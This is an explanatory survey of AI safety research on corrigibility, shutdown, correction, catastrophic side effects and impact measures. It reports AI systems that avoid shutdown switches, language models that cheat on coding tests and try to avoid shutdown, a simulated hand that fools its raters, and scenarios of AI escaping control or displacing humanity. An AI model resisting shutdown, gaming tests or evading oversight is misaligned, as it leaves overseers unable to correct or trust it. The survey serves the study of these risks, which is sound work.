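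Engineers can do better in this example by giving the robot a switch that shuts it down on command. The human orders the safe action, and then orders shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores that order but then shuts down and earns 0, for an average of 0.9. Carey then lets the robot avoid the place where the switch works, and the faulty robot avoids it. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because even a working robot then shuts down instead of doing its job. If the designers set the reward for shutting down to exactly what the robot would otherwise have earned, the result depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or slightly raises the robot's total reward.

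Carey still wants systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified component works, so that their safety doesn't depend on a flawless account of human preferences. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its model of human preferences omits something that matters, and too obedient when the model includes irrelevant extras. For example, a robot whose model leaves out vases might disregard orders that make sense only to someone who cares about vases. As a more modest precaution than Carey's, designers who want to err towards obedience should include more features than they think they need.

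### Making correction the goal itself

Some researchers try to build in corrigibility directly, without relying on the system's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments where a system can either shut down and earn nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward and permanently receive more than twice the normal maximum. It proves that one ordinary reward signal cannot meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in all such environments. The paper instead proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority. Safety rewards place hard limits on tampering, catastrophic actions and the response to shutdown before the task reward counts.

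Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, goes further and would make corrigibility a system's only goal, as he explained in an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025. Developers have usually tried to add corrigibility to a system that also has another aim, such as curing cancer. Harms thinks this is fragile because the other aim gives the system a reason to resist shutdown. He would reward a system for accepting changes, giving up power and reporting possible problems, and would give it no moral values.

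If this worked, developers would not have to specify human values before building the system. But they would still have to specify corrigibility, and training could produce a poor imitation of it. A system with no moral values would have no reason of its own to refuse a cruel operator. Harms himself calls the approach extremely dangerous and would prefer to slow AI development.

Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed from his proposal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) sets out a plan for researching the proposal but reports no results. One planned experiment would compare ways for a model to keep track of whom it answers to and what that person wants, including conversation history, written instructions, changes to the model's weights and an external memory. The researchers would score each method on accuracy, stability, ease of updating and resistance to manipulation.

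*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports experiments on a related method that modifies an existing goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates. Some experiments use simple grid worlds, including one that tests whether an agent will accept a new goal. In another, the researchers gave language models coding tasks that could be passed only by exploiting the tests. The models cheated about 90% of the time, and the experimental setup caught nearly every case. The researchers then checked whether the models would try to avoid shutdown. Prompting the models to pursue the modified goal greatly reduced their attempts to do so.

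That result fits the case for oversight, since a system can behave badly and still let people stop it. But the researchers put the modified goal in a prompt, so the result shows that the models could follow such an instruction in these tasks. It is weaker evidence about a system whose training gave it other aims. The cheating was also easy to catch, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the harm is hard to see.

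### When late correction is good enough

Whether mistakes can be reversed matters as much as whether the system accepts correction. Late correction is enough only when the stakes are low. According to Christiano, this requires that people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain, and that AI systems cannot quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

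In the formal version, an AI makes T decisions. The value of a decision is how well things go if the system makes it and then behaves well at every later step. Let ρ (rho) be the largest possible difference in value between two choices at one step. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before developers can train the system on what has just happened. Christiano's goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

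ρ × k × √T

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions worth at most 1 unit each, so 10,000 units are at stake. If developers can retrain after every decision, and the constant is 1, the shortfall is at most 100 units, or 1%. If retraining lags by 50 decisions, the limit rises to 5,000 units, or half of everything at stake. If one decision could destroy all 10,000 units, the limit is 1 million units, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the total at stake.

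Retraining is enough in this setting because developers do not have to anticipate new situations. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but developers then retrain it on the decisions that now arise. Its total shortfall is the sum of small shortfalls on individual decisions. Standard results on learning from a stream of data show that this total grows only as fast as the square root of the number of decisions, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks.

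Those results hold for *convex* problems, whose error surface is shaped like a bowl. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano expects something similar to hold there. He argues that if training fails to find the best version of a network, that failure handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike.

Christiano uses the low-stakes assumption to isolate part of the problem, and recognises that many of the failures people fear would be abrupt and irreversible. The other part is handling catastrophes, which he says he doesn't quite know how to formulate. His argument also assumes that developers can score each decision correctly, but nobody can compute the true value of a decision whose effects may take years to appear. He warns that even low-stakes decisions could be dangerous, because many small changes that people don't understand could add up to serious harm.

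One reader of Christiano's proposal has since said that the low-stakes problem is mostly solved, and is encouraged that people now worry more about deceptive systems acting abruptly. If the problem is mostly solved, most of the remaining danger lies in cases where the low-stakes assumption doesn't hold.

### Mistakes an aligned system can still make

Wei Dai asked Christiano how wrong a system can be about someone's values and still count as aligned. Dai imagined a system that usually works out what its user wants but fails to notice that the user objects to "mindcrime", running simulations detailed enough to contain suffering minds. He could not see where to draw the line between a mistake like this and one so severe that the system is no longer trying to do what the user wants.

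Christiano replied that people will almost certainly never build an AI that knows every relevant fact about their preferences and never makes a moral mistake. Anyone who talks about safe AI must therefore mean something milder, he argued. A sensible system would weigh the benefit of learning more about what people want against the burden of asking, and the risk of catastrophe against the harm of doing nothing. He admitted that nobody, including himself, had convincingly defined this milder standard.

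Dai suggested measuring alignment by how much of the universe's potential value a system would achieve with infinite computing power. Christiano objected that nobody will build such a system and that the measure doesn't cover the mistakes a real one would make with limited knowledge. He preferred to distinguish the two kinds of failure by example. A system that overlooks mindcrime makes a moral error while trying to help, whereas one that plots to kill everyone is not trying to help, since it hides the plot knowing that people would object.

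Christiano's reply refutes the claim that safety requires a complete account of human values, but it does not show that the remaining errors are small. He conceded that an AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what people want. Under his definition, an aligned AI could also make errors such as accepting too high a risk of extinction or giving in to someone who threatens to blow up the world. Another participant in the discussion wanted a stricter definition of alignment, under which a moral error by the developers would not automatically cause a catastrophe. Failsafes and review would have to add that protection to Christiano's version.

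### Catching mistakes early

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detection matters more than prevention, much as an alarm protects a house better than a lock does. He is thinking mainly of people who want AI to help them build weapons. Someone the model refuses can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, but to avoid detection they have to go unnoticed on every query.

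Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one answer. But if each attempt has even a 10% chance of raising an alarm, the chance that all 50 go unnoticed is about 0.5%. Barak adds that monitors can flag doubtful cases without making the model less useful to honest users, and that developers can learn from the flagged cases.

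Part of this reasoning applies even more strongly to side effects, because a system with core alignment doesn't try to evade detection and may itself report the problem. But a dangerous side effect may come from a single action, which gives monitors fewer chances to catch it than they have with an attacker who needs many answers.

Barak also wants AI to follow detailed specifications, and interpret them in ways ordinary people would find reasonable, rather than work out from general principles what is best for humanity. This would make specifying values more manageable, because people could amend the rules as gaps appeared, as they do with laws. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make AI comply reliably enough for high-stakes uses.

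### Whether each system can improve the next

In the last step of the argument, AI systems help correct their successors. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* defends a version of this in reply to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its proposal, developers would first train agents to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months and that people can still check. They would then ask these agents to build a system that follows instructions on 24-month tasks, and repeat the process. The essay calls this a "basin of instruction following", in which partly aligned systems build better aligned ones, and none has to align a successor vastly smarter than itself.

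Weaker systems can check a stronger one in several ways. Many 12-month agents could together grade one 24-month agent. They could also collect old forecasting questions and hide the answers from the 24-month agent, which would let them grade work they could not do themselves.

The essay also cites encouraging evidence from current models. Models trained to follow instructions when answering questions in English also followed instructions about programming and in other languages. Some other optimists think current models genuinely care about behaving well and would probably still care if they were more intelligent. These optimists concede that they can't know what will happen when systems keep learning after release.

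Critics replied that the plan is circular, because developers need a trustworthy system to start it. They pointed to an early experiment with human ratings in which a simulated hand fooled the raters by only appearing to hold a ball. Arguments about whether a new system is safe could fool people in the same way. The essay answers that developers need to align only the first system, which need not be much smarter than they are. It claims only that the book's arguments are compatible with a probability of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%, not that the plan will probably work.

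Barak doubts a related plan, in which developers build an expert AI researcher and have it solve alignment before they deploy powerful AI. He expects companies to be using AI agents widely in risky settings by the time such a researcher exists. He also expects safety to come from many overlapping measures, some of which developers need to build now. He compares the task to improving safety in commercial aviation, which took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about 100, and he doubts that AI developers have that long.

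Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, debated a similar question with Yudkowsky in late 2021. They agreed that systems capable of changing the world would need to predict consequences and search for ways around obstacles, and that this kind of reasoning is dangerous when it serves a bad goal. Shah thought there was a real chance that AI would end up with a goal good enough to avoid catastrophe even without much alignment work. Yudkowsky expected catastrophe by default, because training selects for ability and most goals give a capable system reasons to seek power.

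Shah also thought simple precautions could keep people safe up to higher levels of AI ability. For example, a system might only describe a plan and leave people to carry it out. The plan could then cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people following it didn't realise what it would do. Yudkowsky replied that any plan powerful enough to save the world would be that complicated. He imagined megabytes of instructions that no human could check, written for tiny machines that place trillions of atoms.

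Yudkowsky and Shah each thought the other's story lacked detail. Yudkowsky said that optimists avoid describing what their safe AI would do, because a specific example would be either too weak to matter or too dangerous to trust. Shah said that people who predict doom rarely explain how the AI became misaligned enough to cause extinction. Their disagreement depends largely on whether AI can do valuable safety work while people still understand its plans. Shah expected AI reasoning to deepen gradually, which would give people time to use AI this way, and he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change.

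### Several chances to avoid disaster

Christiano's optimism doesn't depend on any one of these arguments. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he describes several "saving throws", a role-playing game term for a last chance to escape harm. There may be no serious alignment problem. If there is one, developers may cope with it as they go, or researchers may find a theoretical solution in advance. If nobody solves it, people may decide not to build the dangerous systems. Even an unaligned AI might not be that bad, though he gives this possibility little weight.

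He also doubts the argument that good goals are too rare for developers to find. Programs that do someone's taxes are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, yet people write them. Selecting a good goal may still be harder, because it is harder to tell whether a goal is good than whether a tax return is right.

If four saving throws each had an independent 50% chance of failing, all four would fail about 6% of the time. But Christiano points out that failures may be correlated, because a civilisation that cannot solve the technical problem may also be bad at agreeing not to build dangerous AI. Suppose each saving throw fails 20% of the time in a competent world and 80% of the time in an incompetent one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all four fail rises to about 21%. But Christiano also thinks partial successes in several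 areas may together be enough.

He put the expected loss from failing to align AI at about 10% of the future's value, and told AI Impacts that he had made the number up. The estimate covers only cases in which developers try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't trying to. It excludes most of the other risks people worry about, including catastrophes caused by a system that is trying to help.

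## The case that catastrophic side effects are more likely than not

Some people think that even a system with core alignment will probably cause a catastrophe, because good intentions determine only what the system tries to do. The task may be too hard for it, the institution that set the task may want the wrong thing, other systems' work may conflict with its own, and the infrastructure it runs on may change in ways nobody planned.

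### Tasks at the edge of competence

A more capable system makes fewer mistakes on the same task, but people will ask it to do things that nobody has done before, and some of those attempts will fail.

Suppose an insect is destroying a staple crop, and a government asks an aligned system for help. The system designs a genetic change that will spread through the insect population and wipe it out. It truthfully tells ministers that there is a 2% chance the change will reach other insects, including crop pollinators, and it recommends a trial on an island. The ministers fear a famine and order the release at once. The change reaches the pollinators, and nobody can recall it.

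If governments approved 35 such projects, each with an independent 2% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure would be 51%. Losing the pollinators would be a disaster, but humanity would probably survive it. If each project instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, it would take about 7,000 projects to bring the chance of extinction above 50%. Failed attempts therefore make catastrophe likely only if people try a great many dangerous projects, or if each one is much riskier than in this example.

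The system's warning didn't help because the ministers ignored it. A system also can't warn people about something missing from its model of the world. In the discussion of Will Petillo's essay *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), one participant cited a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though the company had tightened its controls after two earlier crashes. The participant imagined that a worker distracted by a text message forgot the bolts, and an inspector having a bad day missed the mistake. In this account, each lapse was too small for anyone to plan for, but together they caused the aircraft to lose its door.

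A critic in the same discussion pointed out that engineers run very complicated systems with very low failure rates. People can also choose tasks below the limit of their ability and put the spare effort into backups. This is good advice for the ministers, who could have held the island trial. But aviation became safe partly because investigators could learn from crashes that each killed hundreds of people at most, while nobody would be left to learn from a project that ended humanity.

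### Institutions that serve the measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a slower disaster, in which institutions keep getting better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can show a campaigner how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that within a few weeks. Machine learning widens the gap between our ability to reach easily measured goals and our ability to reach other goals, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever raises the score.

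A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first the AI does this by improving policing. Later the easiest gains come from hiding the force's failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating residents. People notice, choose better measures and ban the worst tactics, and for a while this works. But the system becomes so complex that unaided people can no longer choose better measures, so they automate that job too and judge the results by another measure. Eventually, anyone who attempts a large reform is working against millions of systems, each raising some simple score.

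Christiano presents this scenario as one of the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", so it mainly concerns badly specified values. A system with core alignment would tell the police chief that suppressing complaints was making the city more dangerous, and ask what the chief really wanted.

However, the chief might really want fewer complaints, because promotion depends on how many there are. An aligned system would then do what its operator intended, and the residents would suffer.

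This kind of harm is slow enough to reverse if people recognise it, but Christiano doubts there will be a moment when they all do. People really would be getting richer for a while, and informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether things were going well. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. On the related danger of AI systems that seek influence, he adds that a society good at stopping small failures may never have the medium-sized failure that would prompt a strong response.

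People may also have less time to correct problems than the 2019 account suggests. Semafor reported in September 2026 that Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His warning is about loss of control, so it doesn't show that aligned systems are dangerous.

### Obedient systems that do harm together

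Many systems can each obey their owners and still together cause harm that no owner wanted. UC Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell call this "diffusion of responsibility" in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage.

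Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story about a "production web", which is much harder to reverse. Companies adopt software that advises managers, and then let it replace them. Firms that keep human workers can't match their automated competitors' prices, so they close. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, because they make deals faster than people can. Eventually they need nothing from anyone else. Most people are better off for years, since goods are cheap and many workers who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire.

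The harm then builds too gradually for people to organise against it. Auditors learn little because the automated companies keep few records people can read. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies have the wrong goals, people depend on them for basic needs, and the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people shut down the web of companies and endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the companies or die before they can defend themselves.

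Bad value specification contributes here too. The companies' systems learned their goals by imitating business leaders, and came to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. But each system may be doing roughly what its company's leaders wanted, so checking the systems one at a time might reveal nothing wrong.

An aligned system could foresee the loss of farmland and warn its company's board. If only that board acted on the warning, the company would lose business to competitors and the farmland would disappear anyway. The warning is useful only if someone can restrain all the companies at once. Critch and Russell therefore want regulators who can see how computing systems interact across the world. In their story, people have years to create such regulators before they come to depend on the companies, but have little reason to do so while life is improving.

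### Who puts the risk above one half

*TASRA* offers the production web as an illustration, but in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch later estimated an 85% chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He divided this probability between two routes to extinction, both beginning with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human work. He estimated an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029.

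| Route to extinction | Probability | When most of the risk falls | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | 28 points before 2030 | Before 2040 |
| People gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI | A further 50% | 40 points between 2030 and 2040 | Between 2040 and 2050 |

The dated parts of this forecast add up to 68%. In the discussion of another copy of the post, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch gives a higher figure, an 85% chance that everyone will be dead by 2050. He also confirms that the two routes don't overlap. If a loss of control leads to extinction through automated industry, he counts it in the 35%.

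A system that escapes control lacks core alignment, so only the gradual route to extinction is relevant to side effects. Critch's figures imply a 65% chance that loss of control does not cause extinction. In those cases, the chance of extinction by the gradual route is 50/65, or about 77%. This is the clearest estimate above one half, but it assumes only that humanity survives the first AGI systems, not that they have core alignment. Humanity might survive poorly aligned systems because of regulation or luck.

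Critch thinks humanity could gradually go extinct even if AI is obedient. In an earlier online exchange, he gave roughly a 50% chance that interactions among many systems would cause extinction some years after individually "safe" AGI systems came into use. His later post explains that obedience wouldn't help because machines would also carry out the wishes of people who tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate such an economy, and to gain power from it until they too are dead. He calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. Some would be greedy or short-sighted, some would hate humanity, and some would think of AI systems as humanity's children.

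Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way. This estimate is one person's impression, and the developers he knows may not resemble the people who will control a future economy. He gives reasons for expecting the gradual route but doesn't derive the 50% figure from them.

His estimate also doesn't fit neatly with the idea of a side effect. Extinction would come through pollution, exhausted resources or war, which most people would not have asked for. But someone who knows that the machines are replacing humanity and keeps them running has accepted the result. To that extent the danger lies in what some humans want, and neither a fuller account of human values nor closer review of the machines' plans would remove it. Critch instead wants to strengthen industries that serve people and not machines,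 such as healthcare, agriculture and education, so that businesses have a lasting interest in keeping humans alive.

One reader objected that technology advanced enough to run an economy without humans would probably kill everyone quickly, by design or by accident, before the slow process could finish. Critch agreed that this was true of extinctions completed within ten years, but his forecast runs to 2050. Another reader argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. They would still need to agree that extinction is coming and that a particular policy would prevent it. AI could help them agree on both, and on Critch's timetable they would have years to use that help.

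This second objection is a good reason to doubt that the process would go unnoticed, but people would still have to act before they lost the power to do so. When a reader asked how humans could keep protecting their industries without economic, political or military power, Critch answered that they couldn't, and that survival almost by definition required keeping some of that power.

A statement in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* also uses the phrase "more likely than not". Its author, who co-wrote the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", thinks it could be more likely than not that humanity will become completely disempowered and go extinct. The statement covers both sudden takeovers by rogue AI and gradual decline, and it doesn't assume that developers have solved alignment. Neither estimate gives the probability that aligned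 systems under competent review will cause a catastrophe by accident.

### Machinery that changes its surroundings

Critch expects some people to let machines replace humanity. A more radical argument is that machines would replace humanity even if everyone, including the machines, wanted to prevent it. The series *Substrate Needs Convergence* claims that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem cannot, even in principle, be made compatible with biological life. A "substrate" is the physical material a system runs on. Petillo summarises the theory in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* without saying whether he believes it.

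Imagine an aligned system runs thousands of automated factories, which it constantly repairs and updates. It can't foresee every effect of every change. One update happens to make some factories slightly quicker to order new equipment for themselves. Those factories expand, and the system copies their settings elsewhere because they perform well. Other accidental changes spread in the same way. After many years, most of the machinery is good at expanding, although nobody chose this as a goal. Heat and toxic chemicals from making computer chips have spread across land that people need to live on.

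The argument has eight premises. No system can fully model the world it acts on, and machinery that modifies itself has effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee. Some of those effects will make parts of the system more inclined to grow, and natural selection will favour those parts. No system can have enough control to restrain them, so their goals gradually replace the system's original ones. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions, and machines have the competitive advantage. The conclusion is that the system eventually destroys all biological life, whatever values it started with.

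Petillo compares the growing parts to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that become cancerous, but a few resist it and kill the patient. He also notes that physicists can predict the pressure of a gas, because the movements of its molecules average out, but not the long-term paths of three bodies orbiting one another, because small errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, even an excellent model's predictions will eventually be wrong.

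Defenders and critics agree that the argument depends mainly on the premise about control, and an example with invented figures shows why. In it, 1,000 machines have acquired a tendency to expand, and their number would grow by 2% a month if nobody interfered. If monitors find and repair 10% of them each month, only about 14 are left after 50 months. If they repair only 1% a month, there are about 1,600 by then. The number grows only if selection adds machines faster than monitors repair them, and Petillo's summary gives neither rate.

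One critic said that the theory assumes an "incompetent superintelligence" that doesn't put enough effort into finding and correcting its own faults. Petillo agreed that such a system would not be competent enough, but said that more effort wouldn't help because, according to the theory, the task is impossible. The critic also suspected that the proofs rely on infinite time, in which anything possible eventually happens. Petillo denied this, and another defender of the theory spoke of a timescale of a few hundred years.

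When a reader asked where to find a proof of the premise, a defender replied that people first had to understand the argument's overall shape, which took long conversations. Petillo claims only that the theory is plausible. Another defender appealed to Rice's theorem, a mathematical result that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave. But the theorem doesn't stop engineers from building a particular program whose behaviour they can verify. A commenter on *The Control Problem*, a post defending the theory, concedes that Forrest Landry's answers about Rice's theorem need more explanation. Landry is one of the theory's main proponents.

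*Deconfusing AI and evolution* gives a further argument for the premise. If a controller keeps the machinery safe, something must correct errors in the controller, something else must correct errors in that, and so on without end. A critic answered that redundancy can stop this regress. Designers could keep many copies of the controller and restore any copy that differs from the rest, so that the controller never changes, and let it manage simpler machines that do change. This answer is convincing for random faults but weaker if all the copies share a design error, because comparing them would reveal no difference.

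Critics also object that the theory's premises would seem to imply that humanity must destroy itself even without AI. Humans can't foresee all the effects of their actions either, and competition rewards human groups that grow at the expense of their surroundings. Petillo replies that people have a lasting reason to stop before they ruin the natural world, because they depend on it, and that machines would have no such reason. This difference is real, but it isn't enough on its own to support the theory. A system with core alignment also has a reason to protect the natural world, because people need it, and the theory's defenders have to show that this reason will fail.

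Another critic argued that people without a superintelligence would also face unforeseen dangers, such as a terrorist with an engineered virus, and would be worse at stopping them than an imperfect protector. The critic added that an aligned system could avoid the long-term problem by helping humanity for 20 years and then destroying itself. A defender objected that someone might build several such systems and that one might refuse to destroy itself.

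The objection that the system would see the problem coming deserves the most weight. One participant compared the system to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will turn him into a monster and, because he loves his neighbours, kills himself before the full moon. If people can work out that an aligned superintelligence will drift, then the superintelligence can too, and it would want to warn them or shut itself down. Defenders of the theory answered that this assumes the system stays aligned long enough to act. But the theory describes a gradual drift, which gives the system time to notice, so their answer works only if the drift weakens the system's concern for people before it recognises the danger.

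### When the people doing the correcting are wrong

Most of these replies depend on people making the right decision once an AI system has warned them. Wei Dai doubts they will, because people's moral instincts come from a narrow range of experience and may fail outside it, much as an image classifier fails on unusual backgrounds.

He gives the example of someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious. A corrigible system would report this and wait for instructions. The player must then decide whether to shut the game down, and nothing in human history has prepared anyone for that question. Leaving the game running isn't safe either, since it may waste resources that could do far more good elsewhere. If the player decides wrongly, the system will carry out the mistake.

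Dai hopes that careful moral reflection can correct poor instincts. Another participant thought reflection was the greater danger, because a person's grand theory might require killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and instinct would be the only reason to object. The discussion then moved towards using reflection and instinct to check each other. That helps when they disagree, but in a truly unfamiliar situation both may be wrong.

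Some researchers would have AI systems learn from idealised people, who make their judgments in safe and familiar surroundings. One objection is that such people would lack the experience they need. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it himself. Defenders replied that idealised people could choose to have such experiences once they were ready. Developers could also train the people who supervise AI systems to be more cautious, but that would not improve other users' judgment.

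Dai applies the same point to Critch's forecast. If individually safe AI systems were competing in ways that endangered humanity, people could ask them to work out an agreement. This would fail if the systems were bad at bargaining and cooperation, which Dai considers partly philosophical problems. He expects there to be too many such problems to solve them all in advance, so he wants developers to build AI that is good at philosophy.

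A player who pauses the game and saves its state can think about the creatures for years, so Dai's argument is strongest for choices that can't wait, such as how to respond when a rival is about to deploy a dangerous system. He puts no number on the risk, but he thinks there probably won't be enough time to put better safeguards in place before someone builds AI that is either unaligned or "aligned-but-unsafe".

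## Limiting side effects without specifying every value

A robot can avoid breaking a vase without knowing that anyone cares about vases, as long as it has a general reason to leave the room as it found it. An impact measure would provide that reason by penalizing the robot for any change to the world, and the designers would only have to specify how to measure change.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains how an impact measure would work alongside human correction. If a faulty reward sends a factory robot to the wrong place, designers can solve the problem by correcting the reward, but that comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. Designers therefore need an impact measure mainly to prevent irreversible mistakes.

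Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general formula:

U = u − μR

Here u is the system's score on its task, R is its impact on the world, and μ (mu) sets how much impact matters compared with the task. The proposal calls for u to have a maximum that the system can easily come close to. Otherwise the system might accept an enormous impact in return for an enormous score.

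### The vase as a calculation

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving the box and loses 1 point for each step. The short route takes 3 steps and breaks the vase, while the long route takes 5 steps and avoids it. Without a penalty for side effects, the short route scores 7 and the long route 5, so the robot breaks the vase. Any penalty above 2 makes it take the long route instead. With a penalty of 3, for example, the short route scores 4.

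The threshold of 2 depends on the layout of the room, not on the value of the vase. If the long route took 9 steps, it would be worth 1, and the penalty would have to be above 6 to make the robot take it. If there were no long route, a robot with a penalty above 7 would leave the box where it was.

Sometimes the robot should take an irreversible action. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would prevent the omelette, however much people wanted it. A penalty is more flexible because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

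Suppose the omelette is worth 7 after the cost of the steps, and the measure treats broken eggs and a broken vase as equally large changes. Any penalty between 2 and 7 gives the right result in both cases. The designers can set the penalty without mentioning eggs or vases, but they must decide how much of the robot's time an unknown object is worth.

### Ways to measure change

The most direct approach is to compare the world with the AI to the world without it. Armstrong and Levinstein use as their baseline a world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. Every action moves some atoms, so the two worlds can never match exactly. They therefore describe each world with a long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is

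R = the largest value, over all worlds w, of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

where X means that the AI was switched on, ¬X means that it wasn't, and V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w. If some combination of values has a 1% chance without the AI and a 1.2% chance with it, the difference is 0.002.

The formula compares probabilities because small actions can have large effects that nobody could predict. For example, an AI might serve a voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter's changed mood might decide a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this as high impact, since many other small events could have decided such an election.

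They think designers would need millions or billions of variables, enough that any plan for gaining great power would disturb at least one. They acknowledge that a system already in control of the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the penalty has to stop the system before it gains control. A broken vase would not noticeably affect any of the variables they mention, so a list like theirs offers more protection against a takeover than against a small accident.

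*Whitelisting*, which Turner proposed in 2018, works on a smaller scale. Designers show the robot examples of acceptable changes, and the robot pays a penalty for any other change:

penalty ∝ total probability that moves between kinds of object by unlisted changes

Suppose the robot is 80% sure it sees a vase, and after a collision it is 80% sure it sees shards. If "vase to shards" is not on the list of allowed changes, the robot is penalized for the probability that shifted from vase to shards. The designers of a cooking robot would put "egg to broken egg" on the list.

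If designers forget to list a harmless change, the robot becomes less useful but not more dangerous. However, the method misses harm that leaves an object looking the same. A robot could wipe a hard drive with a magnet without penalty, because the drive would still be a drive. It is also hard to know how far the robot should generalise from its examples. A robot that may paint red tiles blue can reasonably infer that it may paint blue tiles red, but the same inference about traffic lights could kill someone.

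Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind measure something else: how many situations the robot can no longer bring about. Their *relative reachability* penalty is

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum covers every possible state s of the world, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) is how easily the robot can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula compares the actual state, s_t, with a baseline state, s′, and averages the losses in reachability.

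For example, a room with two vases has four possible states if we ignore the robot's position. Once the robot breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so d = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the four states, so d = 0.75. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the robot can restore the baseline, would be 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

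Relative reachability has a milder form of the same problem. If every state counts equally and time doesn't matter, breaking n vases gives a penalty of 1 − ½ⁿ. The tenth vase adds less than 0.001, and the hundredth adds practically nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback. That would make the measure more sensible, but it would also make it depend on human values again.

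*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Designers give the system a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

reward under AUP = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Q_i(s, a) is how well the system could achieve goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the ordinary task reward, and λ (lambda) sets how strong the penalty is. SCALE is usually the system's total ability to achieve the extra goals if it does nothing, so the result doesn't depend on the units. The table shows the calculation for the step that breaks the vase, using invented figures.

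| Extra goal | Attainable after doing nothing | Attainable after breaking the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers in the vase | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep the floor clean | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Get to the window | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 |

The penalty for breaking the vase is 10/20, or 0.5, multiplied by λ. If λ is above 4, this penalty exceeds 2, and the robot takes the long route. This calculation ignores the smaller penalties on the robot's other steps.

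AUP penalises the robot even for getting closer to the window, because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because a robot that hides from its engineers to avoid correction becomes better able to achieve its goals. If AUP counted only losses, it would not penalise hiding.

AUP works even when the extra goals are random. Turner and colleagues explain that the ability to achieve one goal tends to depend on the same things as the ability to achieve others. For example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly. A robot that protects its ability to pursue many random goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

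### When the baseline is wrong

All these measures compare the world with some alternative, and a poor choice of alternative can make a harmless robot harmful.

| Baseline | What the robot compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the robot began | The robot stops other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The world if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes its own good results |
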